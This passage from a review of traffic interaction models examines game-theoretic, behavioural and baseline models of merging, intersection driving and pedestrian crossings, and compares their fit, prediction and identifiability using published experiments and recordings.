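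In the merge they describe in detail, the through driver starts out egoistic, becomes prosocial when dropping back to open a gap, and turns egoistic again after the merge. An angle that changes this quickly is more a description of what the car is doing than a personality trait, though it can still help a forecast if it lasts a few seconds.

The angle is also impossible to estimate when the cars don't affect each other. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the vehicles were interacting, and it drifted afterwards. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002). That could be a real difference in attitude, but a driver running out of lane may also look competitive if the learned rewards don't fully capture the urgency of merging.

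### Ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles

In October 2026, Khakpour and colleagues ran the most demanding test of a continuous game. They calibrated their game of Washington intersections and compared it with four other models on vehicles left out of its calibration.

Their game has ten parameters per vehicle. Seven describe how someone drives when alone: a desired speed, and weights on keeping to that speed, steering gently, accelerating gently, and having the right position, speed and heading at the destination. The other three are a weight on keeping the Intelligent Driver Model's gap to the car ahead, a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic, and a delay of up to 3 seconds in perceiving what others do. Fixed penalties keep vehicles on their lane routes and discourage contact.

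The solver starts with every vehicle driving to its destination as if the others weren't there. It then approximates the game around these trajectories with one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which it can solve exactly. It moves all the plans part of the way towards that solution, then repeats. To check the result, Khakpour and colleagues held the other vehicles' plans fixed and searched for a better plan for each player. When the solver had converged, 93% to 94% of players could not cut their cost by more than 1%, so the solutions are close to equilibria.

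The outer problem uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the error depends on the parameters and tries the most promising values next. It tests 28 settings for one vehicle while holding the other vehicles' settings fixed, does the same for each remaining vehicle, and then repeats the whole process once. A case with four vehicles requires solving the full game 224 times.

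On the 819 calibration vehicles, SUMO had a mean position error of 1.46 m when calibrated with the same procedure, compared with 1.00 m for the game. These errors measure fit rather than prediction. Each vehicle has ten adjustable parameters for roughly 8 seconds of driving, and the calibration uses the recorded end position and arrival time. Matching the start and end of a trajectory in this way limits how large the position error can be in between.

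### Does it matter that drivers anticipate one another?

Two of the four rival models are versions of the same game, with the same cost terms and solver. In independent planning, each driver minimises their own cost given a fixed forecast of what the others will do. In cooperative planning, all drivers together minimise the sum of their costs.

In the merging example with both weights at 0.04, the game predicts that each driver changes speed by 1.33 m/s. Independent drivers each change speed by 2 m/s because they expect to close the gap alone, and cooperative drivers change speed by 1.6 m/s. If their weights are halved, independent and cooperative planning also give 1.33 m/s, so one encounter can't distinguish them from the game. A second encounter might distinguish independent planning from the game. If the cars have only 3 seconds, the game predicts a change of 1.40 m/s, while independent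 planning with its halved weight predicts 1.02 m/s. Cooperative planning still matches the game because the two drivers in this example are identical.

The Washington data show a similar pattern. When each model was calibrated separately, independent and cooperative planning fit the recordings almost as well as the game, with errors of 1.03 m and 1.05 m, so only prediction could distinguish the three models.

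The third competing model uses inverse reinforcement learning. It learns one reward function for all drivers, samples many possible trajectories and picks the best, assuming the other cars keep their initial speeds. The fourth is SUMO, with nine parameters calibrated per vehicle.

Khakpour and colleagues tested all five models on 96 held-out vehicles from the same intersections. A simulator can't calibrate drivers without data on them, so the researchers gave each vehicle in the game the average parameters of its group. The six groups were defined by movement (left, right or through) and type of intersection (with or without signals). The researchers set the delay to zero because an average delay made the predictions worse. The table gives mean position errors in metres.

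| Model | End location known | Only the route known | Only the route known, vehicles with a partner within 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 4.33 | 7.42 | 8.11 |
| Independent planning | 4.41 | 7.79 | 8.68 |
| Cooperative planning | 4.09 | 7.91 | 8.87 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.36 |
| SUMO | 4.10 | 11.69 | 12.96 |

When the models had the end location but not the arrival time, SUMO had the lowest median position error, though no difference in position error was significant. But SUMO's cars moved much less like real ones, with more than twice the game's acceleration error.

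When the models were given only the route, as in a simulator, the game had the lowest position error. Its error was 0.37 m lower than that of independent planning (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple comparisons), 0.49 m lower than that of cooperative planning (p = 0.014), and 0.61 m lower than that of inverse reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.18 m). Inverse reinforcement learning had lower acceleration errors than the game.

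A tenfold cross-validation on the 819 calibration vehicles gave the same overall result with more data. The table shows how much lower the game's error was than each competing model's, again with only the route known.

| Rival | All vehicles | Vehicles with a partner (521) | Vehicles without one (298) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent planning | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 0.07 m |
| Cooperative planning | 0.32 m | 0.42 m | 0.15 m |
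| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.93 m | 0.93 m | 0.94 m |
| SUMO | 3.61 m | 3.07 m | 4.55 m |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the study that strategic anticipation helps, because the models differ only in how they couple the drivers and the gain is concentrated among vehicles with a partner. The other two rows provide little evidence about game theory. The lead over inverse reinforcement learning is the same for vehicles with and without a partner, and the lead over SUMO is larger for vehicles without one, so most of both leads must come from a better description of how a single car drives through an intersection.

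The game had six sets of parameters while inverse reinforcement learning had one reward for everyone, but this difference doesn't explain much of that lead either. Group averages were only 0.13 m more accurate than a single average for all drivers.

The gain from anticipation is also small. Recorded vehicles in the held-out set averaged 3.2 m/s, so the 0.47 m gain is about 0.15 seconds of travel, while the total error of 7.42 m is more than 2 seconds. About 90% of the squared error lies along the path, so the models mostly get the timing wrong, partly because the recordings omit the signal phases. A model that isn't given the time the light turns green can easily be off by 2 seconds, however well it represents negotiation.

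Khakpour and colleagues also calibrated the game without its interaction terms, so that drivers ignored each other. For calibration vehicles with a partner, including these terms cut the error from 1.03 m to 0.88 m. For held-out vehicles with group-average parameters, the improvement was not significant. The game may therefore beat independent planning partly because independent planners overreact, as they do in the merging example, and not because anticipating the other cars is much better than ignoring them. A driver who ignores the other cars and a car that keeps its speed would have been useful additions to the five models in the main comparison.

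### Which parameters the trajectories determine

Khakpour and colleagues checked identifiability on 120 of the calibration vehicles. They set each parameter to nine values across its range, kept the others at their fitted values and solved the game again. If the position error didn't rise noticeably on either side of the fitted value, they counted the parameter as not identifiable for that vehicle. The last column of the table shows how much the error varies across the range when only the route is known, as a median over vehicles.

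| Parameter | Not identifiable, end point and time given | Range of error, only the route known |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping to desired speed | 0% | 0.96 m |
| Weight on gentle acceleration | 6% | 0.94 m |
| Weight on reaching the destination | 5% | 1.77 m |
| Weight on final speed | 23% | 0.40 m |
| Weight on final heading | 96% | 0.00 m |
| Desired speed | 37% | 6.65 m |
| Weight on gentle steering | 50% | 0.12 m |
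| Weight on gap to car ahead | 21% | 1.61 m |
| Weight on predicted conflicts | 71% | 0.06 m |
| Perception delay | 50% | 0.28 m |

Calibration often can't determine desired speed, because the recorded arrival time already fixes the car's average speed. But desired speed matters more than any other parameter when the arrival time is unknown. This mismatch between the conditions of fitting and use probably contributes to the 7.42 m error.

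The conflict weight is the parameter one would most like to learn from the recordings, but they contain almost no information about it. The model predicts both cars' positions up to 1.5 seconds ahead and adds a penalty proportional to exp(−d²/18), where d is the predicted distance between them in metres. At 3 m the exponential is 0.61. Crossing vehicles in the recordings had a median predicted separation of 9 to 13 m, which gives values between 0.01 and 0.0001. Multiplying numbers this small by 10 or by 1,000 hardly changes the trajectory.

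Testing one parameter at a time can also miss combinations that the data don't determine. On a straight road with nobody nearby, doubling the weights on speed, acceleration and destination together would leave a car's motion almost unchanged, because the fixed lane penalty affects only sideways position. Each weight could pass the test alone even though the data determine only their ratios. This doesn't harm predictions, but it makes two drivers' weights hard to compare.

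### Collisions in tight conflicts

A weight the data can't determine may still control what happens in a simulator. To test this, Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time so the two would arrive within 2 seconds of each other. This gave 93 conflicts, all tighter than any in the recordings. The game drove both vehicles in closed loop, making a new 5-second plan every half second.

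With a conflict weight of 100, these conflicts ended in a collision 43% of the time. A weight of 1,000 reduced the share to 12% and made the braking gentler, because the cars adjusted earlier. The remaining crashes happened because the penalty for contact has an upper limit. When two cars are in exactly the same place, the penalty is about 405 per second. With an acceleration weight of 100, the penalty for braking at 3 m/s² is 450 per second, so a driver with these weights would collide rather than brake.

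The researchers replaced this penalty with a much steeper one based on the cars' rectangular outlines, and none of the 93 conflicts ended in a collision. They also raised the steering weight to 100, which brought the peak sideways acceleration in turns to 1.9 m/s², near the 1.6 m/s² of real drivers. With the higher conflict and steering weights, the cross-validation error fell slightly, from 7.45 m to 7.29 m.

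Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating the parameters that trajectories can determine and setting the others from targets for safety and comfort. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it means that the designer determines how simulated drivers behave in close encounters, and no recording of a comparable conflict exists to check that behaviour against. The 93 conflicts also come from only 12 pairs, so zero collisions is weaker evidence than it sounds.

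### Average drivers and drawn drivers

The prediction test uses group-average parameters, so the model gives every left-turning driver at a signal the same values. Khakpour and colleagues also tried giving each held-out vehicle all ten parameters of one randomly chosen driver from its group. This preserves the relationships between parameters, which drawing each one separately would lose.

| Vehicle speeds, only the route known | Average | Spread across vehicles (standard deviation) | Share of the recorded spread |
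|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 3.20 m/s | 1.67 m/s | 100% |
| Group-average parameters | 3.72 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 81% |
| Drawn parameters | 3.00 m/s | 1.54 m/s | 92% |

Drivers who are all given the average parameters still differ in speed because they start in different situations, so they reproduce as much as 81% of the spread. They also drive too fast, because a trajectory computed from average parameters isn't the average of the individual trajectories. For example, two drivers who cover 30 m at 2 m/s and 6 m/s take 15 and 5 seconds, or 10 on average, but a driver at the average speed of 4 m/s takes 7.5 seconds.

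The group average predicted a particular vehicle's speed and acceleration with lower error than the drawn parameters did. Its position error was higher when only the route was known (7.43 m against 7.04 m), but the difference was not significant. Khakpour and colleagues recommend the average for predicting a given vehicle and draws for populating a simulator.

### One trajectory per run

Like most continuous games, this one returns a single trajectory for each vehicle and no probabilities, so log-likelihood and the Brier score don't apply to it directly. Khakpour and colleagues say that the game can have several equilibria with different passing orders, and that the starting trajectories and the parameters determine which one the solver reaches. They report that the game got the order right in 7 of 8 held-out pairs in which one car waited for a gap, but eight pairs are too few to show much.

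A researcher could get probabilities by solving the same encounter with parameters drawn for 100 different drivers, counting how often the turning car goes first, and scoring that frequency against what happened. Khakpour and colleagues made ten draws per vehicle but averaged the errors instead. The frequencies would reflect differences between drivers, but not the possibility that the same two drivers reach a different equilibrium next time. The computation is manageable for small groups. With only the route known, a typical case took 2.1 seconds to solve on one processor thread, and four vehicles took 10.4 seconds.

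The game itself can also include randomness. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) have each player choose a probability distribution over controls at every moment. They fit the weights by maximum entropy, which makes a trajectory exponentially less likely as its cost rises and is the continuous counterpart of logit choice. Each distribution in their solution is a bell curve around one planned action, so it describes small variations on a plan better than a choice between going and waiting. They tested the method in simulation and on robots but have not yet fitted it to recorded traffic.

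## Experiments on crossing and merging

Recorded traffic contains few close conflicts and usually shows each driver once. In an experiment, researchers can choose the starting positions and speeds, repeat the same encounter with the same people, and create conflicts that would be dangerous on a road. They can also change one condition at a time, such as whether a crossing is marked, and keep everything else the same. If pedestrians in a recording cross more often at marked crossings, the cause may be the markings, slower traffic or a better view.

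### Drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators

In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) linked a driving simulator at the University of Leeds to a room-sized virtual-reality laboratory, so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet in the same virtual street. The 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians formed fixed pairs. The pedestrian waited out of sight behind a bus stop and stepped up to the kerb at a tone, which sounded when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds away. By the time the two could see each other, the car was about a second closer.

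Half of the encounters took place at a zebra crossing, where British drivers must give way to pedestrians, and half at an unmarked crossing. Each pair met 40 times, four times in each of the ten conditions. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe.

At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first when the car was more than 3 seconds away, and nine of the 32 went first every time. At the unmarked crossing, three pedestrians never went first, and very few did when the car was 2 seconds away.

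Kalantari and colleagues compared four game models, which combined two sets of payoffs with two ways of solving the game. The original payoffs, adapted from a 2019 model by Wu and colleagues, weigh the risk of a collision against lost time. The new payoffs also include priority, so going first without the right of way carries a larger risk penalty. The conventional models use the mixed Nash equilibrium. The behavioural ones use a dual accumulator, in which each player keeps a running value for each action and updates it repeatedly:

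new value = γ · old value + (1 − γ) · expected payoff

γ sets how slowly the values change. The expected payoff depends on the other player's current probabilities, which come from the logit formula. The process stops when the probabilities hardly change any more. At that point each value is roughly equal to its expected payoff, so the result is approximately a logit quantal response equilibrium. The process starts with equal values for both actions, which also settles which equilibrium it reaches if there are several.

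The fifth model was a logit model without any game. It used the car's arrival time, the pedestrian's waiting time and the type of crossing to predict whether the pedestrian would go first.

The researchers fitted every model by maximum likelihood and estimated the payoff parameters separately for each pair. In the best model, all pairs shared the accumulator's two parameters. The results in the table come from Kalantari's thesis, *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (2023). The errors are root-mean-square differences between predicted and observed probabilities. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is like the AIC but penalizes each parameter more heavily with this many observations.

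| Model | Parameters | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, Nash (baseline) | 96 | 0.262 | 0.339 | 1,284 | 1,778 |
| New payoffs, Nash | 160 | 0.237 | 0.568 | 1,985 | 2,810 |
| Original payoffs, accumulator | 99 | 0.209 | 0.290 | 1,157 | 1,667 |
| New payoffs, accumulator | 162 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 706 | 1,541 |
| Logit, no game | 128 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 885 | 1,544 |

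The paper reports that the best behavioural model cut the baseline's error by 70% at the zebra and 67% at the unmarked crossing, but the errors in the table give 66% and 59%. Both improvements are still large, but the baseline was a weak comparison. It could not represent priority, because its payoffs don't depend on the type of crossing and each pair had one set of parameters for both types. The logit model could, and its BIC is almost the same as that of the best game-theoretic model.

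All these figures measure fit, because the researchers scored the models on the same trials they had fitted them to. Each pair had two blocks of 20 trials, so the researchers could easily have tested prediction by fitting the models to the first block and predicting the second.

### Which Nash equilibrium failed

Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users can't be expected to follow the Nash equilibrium. Their best evidence comes from comparing the two models with the new payoffs, which differ only in how they solve the game. Over 1,279 crossings, the log-likelihood is −832 with the Nash solution and −191 with the accumulator, compared with −887 for a coin flip.

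The Nash model did this badly because each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the other player's payoffs. The new payoffs penalize a driver more for going first at a zebra. To keep the driver indifferent between going and waiting, the pedestrian must go first less often. Suppose the car is 4 seconds away, the pedestrian needs 3.5 seconds to cross, and the other parameters have middling values from the ranges allowed in the study. The pedestrian's equilibrium probability of going first is then 0.95 at the zebra and 0.97 at the unmarked crossing. No parameters in those ranges can reverse this order while keeping the probabilities valid, so the model could not reproduce the main effect in the data.

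The game also has two pure equilibria, in which one side goes and the other waits. In one of them the pedestrian goes and the driver yields, which is what happened at the zebra crossing whenever the car was more than 3 seconds away. The study did not test a model in which right of way determines the pure equilibrium, with some allowance for errors. The results are therefore strong evidence against the mixed equilibrium as a description of crossing, but much weaker evidence against Nash equilibrium in general.

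Kalantari and colleagues also compared the number of steps the accumulator takes to settle with how long pedestrians took to start crossing. The correlation was weak (0.21).

### Hesitating, stopping short and speeding up

Who goes first is only part of a crossing. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, started from five habits that earlier studies had observed in real traffic and looked for the simplest model that would produce them all:

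- **Short-stopping:** a driver who is yielding brakes harder than necessary and stops well before the crossing.
- **Priority assertion:** a driver who is not going to yield speeds up.
- **Gap acceptance hesitation:** a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding.
- **Yield acceptance hesitation:** a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
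- **Early yield acceptance:** a pedestrian starts to cross before the yielding car has stopped.

In every version of the model, drivers and pedestrians adjust their speed in small steps and choose the adjustment with the highest value. In the simplest version, they look only half a second ahead. This version produced yield acceptance hesitation and early yield acceptance, but none of the other three behaviors.

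The researchers then added beliefs about the other person's intentions, using a method from behavioural game theory in which each person predicts the other by applying a logit formula to the other's payoffs. Some versions with these beliefs produced gap acceptance hesitation, but none produced short-stopping or priority assertion, because a driver who looks half a second ahead sees no benefit in influencing a pedestrian.

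Short-stopping and priority assertion appeared when people in the model considered both the long-term value of going first or second and how their own actions would affect the other person's. Braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who is then likely to go sooner, so the driver loses less time overall. The braking therefore acts as a signal, although the model's payoffs don't reward signalling.

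This version no longer produced gap acceptance hesitation, which returned once the researchers added noise to what people see. For example, walking on might be worth −3 to a pedestrian if the car is 3 seconds away, 0.5 if it is 4 seconds away and 1 if it is 5 seconds away. A pedestrian who knows that the car is 4 seconds away keeps walking, but one who thinks 3 and 5 seconds are equally likely expects −1 and slows down, although the average estimate is still 4 seconds. Adding noise directly to the values, which makes them too high as often as too low, did not have this effect.

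The last two ingredients were Bayesian perception and gradual accumulation of evidence. In Bayesian perception, people combine noisy observations into a best estimate of the other person's position and speed. With gradual accumulation, they act only once the evidence clearly favors one option. Support for both came from an experiment in which 60 people made 7,200 crossings between virtual cars. When the second car yielded, the crossing times had two peaks, one early and one when the car had almost stopped. Only versions of the model with both ingredients reproduced this pattern.

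Markkula and colleagues then predicted who would go first in 1,280 encounters between drivers and pedestrians. These were the linked-simulator encounters that Kalantari and colleagues had used, but Markkula and colleagues did not fit their model to them. They drew 500 parameter sets from those that had passed the earlier tests and discarded any that left someone stuck. The model's predictions tracked how the outcome changed with the car's distance and with whether there was a zebra crossing.

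Predicting new encounters is a harder test than the one Kalantari and colleagues set their models. However, the comparison covers only ten average frequencies, and the researchers judged it from a graph rather than a score. They also did not test a simpler model on the same data. A gap-acceptance rule with typical values from earlier studies, for example, would also predict that pedestrians go first more often when the car is further away.

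The five habits are weaker evidence than the new encounters, because the researchers kept adding assumptions until the model produced those habits. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of theories might explain the same data as well or better. They also note that the simulated drivers speed up less than real ones when refusing to yield.

### Merging by watching the other car

Siebinga, who had objected to game-theoretic driver models, tested an alternative model with colleagues in a merging experiment. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) describes the starting positions and speeds, which were chosen so that the two cars would collide if neither driver did anything. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink give the full procedure and the model in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023).

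Nine pairs of volunteers watched a screen showing, from above, two roads that joined at a single point. Each volunteer controlled one car's acceleration but could not steer. The cars travelled at about 10 m/s, with one sometimes slightly faster or further ahead. Neither car had right of way, and the drivers could not see or hear each other. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. Each pair faced 11 starting conditions ten times each, giving 990 merges in total.

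The car on course to reach the merge point first usually merged first. If both were on course to arrive together, the slower car usually went first, since it was closer to the merge point during the approach. Drivers tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch to another instead of adjusting continuously. In some pairs, one driver did nearly all the work of avoiding a collision.

In the model, each driver has a plan for the next few seconds and a belief, expressed as a probability distribution, about where the other car will be. The belief comes from the other car's position, speed and acceleration, which the researchers treat as communication. The plan and the belief together determine the driver's perceived risk of collision. A driver changes the plan only when this risk passes a personal threshold, or when it has been low long enough for the driver to return to normal driving.

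For example, suppose one driver expects the other car to be 5 m behind at the merge point, with a standard deviation of 4 m, and the cars collide if their centres are within 4.5 m. The risk is then about 0.44. If the second driver perceives the same risk, and the first driver's threshold is 0.4 and the second's is 0.5, only the first driver acts. Once that driver has increased the expected distance to 8 m, the risk is 0.19 and the second driver does not need to act. This is how the model explains pairs in which only one driver acts.

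Siebinga and colleagues fitted two thresholds to each driver and set ten other parameters by hand. The model reproduced the stepwise accelerations and the unequal effort within pairs. Its average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m, compared with 4.5 m for the human drivers, and the simulated drivers crashed in 29 of 990 merges, compared with 28 for the humans. Speed affected who went first less in the model than in the human data, and the model matched the gaps of particular pairs in particular conditions less well. Some simulated drivers also braked to a complete stop, which no human did.

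Siebinga and colleagues fitted and scored their model on the same merges, and did not fit a game-theoretic model to them. Their results show that their model can describe the behaviour, but not that it does so better than a game-theoretic one would.

### A test on recorded lane changes

De Roodt extended the model to steering and several cars, then tested it on highD. From the recordings, de Roodt took 600 situations in which a driver was behind a slower vehicle, half with a large speed difference and half with a small one, and simulated each ten times. People often pull out long before a collision becomes likely, so de Roodt added a second trigger that builds up as the next lane offers a speed advantage.

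| | Large speed difference | Small speed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers who changed lane | 36% | 15% |
| Model drivers who changed lane | 36% | 22% |
| Model made the same choice as the human | 85% | 88% |
| A rule that always predicts staying in lane | 64% | 85% |

There were no collisions in the 6,000 runs, and the car left the road in six. This is far better than the reward-based model, which often failed the first stage of Siebinga's two-stage test. The match with individual drivers is also good when the speed difference is large. When the difference is small, the model is only about 3 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the situation.

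Even these figures may overstate how well the model performs, because de Roodt took each driver's preferred speed from the maximum speed in the recording. A driver who pulls out to overtake usually speeds up afterwards, so the preferred speed can indicate that the driver changed lane.

The model was weakest at what its authors call communication. Human drivers in the left lane began to slow soon after another car started to pull out. Simulated drivers waited until the car had almost crossed the line, because they extrapolated its motion without inferring what its driver intended. They also ignored indicators.

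### Are merging drivers playing a game?

Siebinga and colleagues base their alternative on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, accepting a good enough solution instead of searching for the best one. A driver who keeps the same acceleration until the risk becomes uncomfortable is satisficing, whereas a player who constantly recalculates the best response would adjust all the time. They also argue that drivers communicate their plans to each other through the way they move.

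The experiment supports the first point, at least against games that assume continuous optimisation. Even so, its findings can be added to a game. If the effort of making a new plan lowers a driver's payoff by 0.2 and the new plan raises it by only 0.1, keeping the old plan is the best choice, so stepwise acceleration can be rational. Drivers who differ in how much they dislike changing speed will share the work unequally, just as drivers with different risk thresholds do. Quantal response and level-k models already allow for errors and limited reasoning. The drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' model still optimise speed and comfort each time they replan.

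A pure Nash equilibrium also has one driver always giving way while the other carries on. But the pairs stayed together for 110 merges, long enough to learn who usually gives way, and strangers on a motorway have no such history.

The argument about communication supports the rival account less than it first seems to, because the drivers in that account carry out their plans and watch the other car but never move in a particular way to send a message. The drivers in Markkula and colleagues' model do this when they stop short, and that model includes payoffs and reasoning about the other person. Siebinga and colleagues support their own view by citing the half-second version of the same model, which shows that a simple payoff isn't enough.

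This flexibility makes game-theoretic models harder to test. A modeller who can add a replanning penalty, a personal aversion to braking and a level of reasoning for each driver can describe almost any merge after the fact. The risk-threshold model has a smaller version of the same problem, with 36 thresholds for 18 people. Researchers could use the 990 merges to help decide between the two kinds of model by fitting both to seven of the eleven starting conditions and predicting the other four.

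### From the simulator to the road

Kalantari checked the crossing results against real traffic. In May 2022, sensors on lamp posts recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each. One of the crossings was staggered, with a refuge in the middle. A search for cars and pedestrians arriving within 7 seconds of each other found 813 possible interactions, and 562 remained after a check of the videos.

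The general pattern was the same on the road as in the simulator. Pedestrians went first more often when the car was further away, and the two curves for the staggered crossing were close. However, drivers who yielded lost an average of 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 2.6 seconds on the road, where most were already travelling more slowly when the encounter began. Pedestrians also walked more slowly in the laboratory.

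The models' ranking carried over less well. When Kalantari refitted all five models to the road data, the best behavioural model still had the lowest AIC, at 367, but the original Nash model had 375 and the logit model 377. In the simulator, the Nash model had been 578 points behind.

The Nash model probably caught up for two reasons. Both real crossings were zebras, so its inability to tell zebras from unmarked crossings no longer mattered. On the road data, each model also used one set of parameters for everyone, while in the simulator the payoffs could adapt to each pair. The road data has no unmarked crossings, where the Nash model looked worst.

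Kalantari also used the parameters fitted to the 32 simulator pairs, without refitting, to predict the 562 real outcomes. None of the models predicted them well. Someone building a traffic simulator could therefore reuse the form of these models but would have to re-estimate the parameters from local recordings.

The selection of encounters makes the comparison somewhat less certain. Kalantari removed 131 encounters in which the car went first and the pedestrian showed no sign of reacting, leaving 133 in which the car went first and 429 in which the pedestrian did. Some of the 131 pedestrians may have seen the car early and waited, which would count as an interaction in most games.

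Merging has had no equivalent check. The volunteers could see both cars from above, unlike drivers on a ramp, and the penalty for crashing was a 20-second pause. They crashed in 2.8% of merges, far more often than drivers do on real motorways. If people choose more carefully when more is at stake, a precision parameter or risk threshold estimated in the laboratory will make simulated drivers too careless. Siebinga and colleagues report that drivers also adjust the accelerator and brake in steps on real roads, so this habit is more likely to carry over to real traffic than the size of the gaps or the number of crashes.

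## Comparing game models with simple baselines

Kang and Rakha compared their model with other merging games, and Albaba and Yildiz compared theirs with random drivers. Neither comparison shows whether modeling drivers' reasoning about one another helps to predict what they do. A game can predict well for simpler reasons, for example because its payoffs include useful measurements such as the size of the gap. To find out which part of a game improves its predictions, a researcher has to compare it with several baselines that each leave out a different part.

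### Six baselines

| Baseline | How it predicts | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | Gives every driver the same probability, the share in the training data | The game learns something from the situation |
| Constant speed | Assumes that both cars keep their speed, so the one due to arrive first goes first | The game predicts how drivers change their motion |
| Gap-acceptance rule | Predicts that a driver goes if the gap is longer than a critical gap | The game does more than compare one number with a threshold |
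| Logistic regression | Turns a weighted sum of the game's own inputs into a probability | The structure of the game adds something to its inputs |
| Non-strategic version of the game | Keeps the payoffs and errors, but gives each driver a fixed forecast of the others | Anticipating other drivers' responses helps |
| Flexible learned model | Learns any pattern in the inputs | Little predictable behaviour is left to explain |

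The baselines can make different predictions. In the left turn described earlier, the turning car would reach the crossing point in 3 seconds and the oncoming car in 4, so the constant-speed baseline predicts that the turning car goes first. A gap-acceptance rule predicts that it waits. According to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), drivers at stop signs typically need a gap of about 6 seconds to cross a road and 4 seconds to merge. If most drivers wait here, a game model that predicts waiting beats the constant-speed baseline but only ties with the gap rule.

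Simple baselines can also give probabilities. Ahmed's lane-changing model draws critical gaps from a distribution, and *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) puts an error distribution around constant-speed predictions. The resulting model had better likelihood scores than comparable published baselines.

Rahmani and colleagues write that Kita showed game theory to explain merging better than fixed gap thresholds do. A fixed threshold is the easiest version of the rule to beat, though. Drivers near the end of a ramp probably accept shorter gaps, and a threshold that shrinks with the remaining distance would capture this without a game. Logistic regression can include the distance, the speeds and anything else the game uses:

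P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁·gap + b₂·speed + b₃·distance left)))

The logit formula for quantal response is the same as logistic regression if the payoffs are weighted sums of the regression's inputs and don't depend on what the other driver does. Logistic regression is therefore close to a quantal response game without the strategic part.

Comparing a game with its non-strategic version tests anticipation more directly, because nothing else changes. The game that Khakpour and colleagues fitted to intersections beat its non-strategic version by 0.33 m, but few of the studies above include such a comparison. A flexible learned model instead estimates how well any model could predict from the same inputs, so a game is unlikely to beat it when data are plentiful.

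### How much of the possible improvement a model makes

Suppose that 90% of through drivers at an on-ramp yield. Always predicting "yield" is then right 90% of the time. The observed-frequency baseline gives yielding a probability of 0.9 every time, and its average loss (the negative log-likelihood per decision) is

−0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

Drivers in identical situations do different things, so no model can reduce the loss to zero. A game model's improvement over a baseline is therefore easier to judge as a share of the largest possible improvement. Suppose the baseline's loss is 0.325, the game model's is 0.30, and the best achievable loss is 0.20. The game model reduces the loss by 0.025 out of a possible 0.125, or 20%.

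Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this share a model's completeness:

completeness = (baseline loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − best achievable loss)

In one application, to laboratory games, they estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts that people will make the choice most common among others who played the same game. In 359 games with three actions per player, guessing at random was wrong 66% of the time, a cognitive hierarchy model 49% and the lookup table 41%. The model was therefore 68% complete. In games where one action was clearly the best reply to an opponent choosing at random, the model was 97% complete.

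These figures are weak evidence that people reason about their opponents. In every game, the fitted model rated the level-1 action most likely, so a model without higher levels would have scored the same.

Completeness also depends heavily on the baseline. A coin flip has a log loss of 0.693 per decision, and measured from there, the merging game above is 80% complete instead of 20%. Always predicting the observed frequency would be 75% complete. Logistic regression is a more informative baseline. Suppose it has a loss of 0.24 and a better game has a loss of 0.22. Measured from the observed frequency, this game is 84% complete, but the regression reaches 68% with the same inputs. The game's structure removes half of the avoidable loss that remains after the regression, 0.02 of 0.04.

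Lookup tables don't work for traffic because no two merges are alike. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest methods that assume similar behaviour in similar situations, which is roughly what a flexible learned model does. But the learned model's loss is probably higher than the true minimum, since a better model may exist, and using it as the minimum makes the game look more complete than it is. With little data, the learned model may even predict worse than the game, and the game's completeness would then exceed 100%.

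A model can also score highly just because it is flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports restrictiveness alongside completeness, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two. Researchers measure restrictiveness by checking how well a model can fit synthetic data, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains. A restrictive model fits most synthetic data badly, so a good fit to real data is more impressive. Sarkar and colleagues' game was hardly restrictive, because its payoff weights could differ in each of 4,396 encounters.

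The usual measure assumes that a model uses its best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring a theory on the whole distribution of its predictions, so that a theory with many badly fitting parameter values scores lower. This would suit game-theoretic driver models whose weights or λ come from another study or the modeller's judgement.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

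Most recorded decisions are easy to predict, so a simple baseline can match a good model's accuracy. Suppose the on-ramp has two kinds of merge. In 80% of merges, the merging car is clearly ahead and 98.5% of through drivers yield. In the other 20%, the cars are level and 56% yield. Overall, 90% yield, and a model that predicts both probabilities exactly has an average loss of 0.20 per decision, as in the example above. But yielding is more likely than not in both kinds of merge, so this model's accuracy is 90%, the same as always predicting "yield".

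*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) fitted four quantal response models of cut-ins, lane changes into a tight gap ahead of another car, to highD. Drivers stayed in their lane in 78.5% of the samples, so always predicting "stay" would have been more accurate than the best model, which was right 76.4% of the time.

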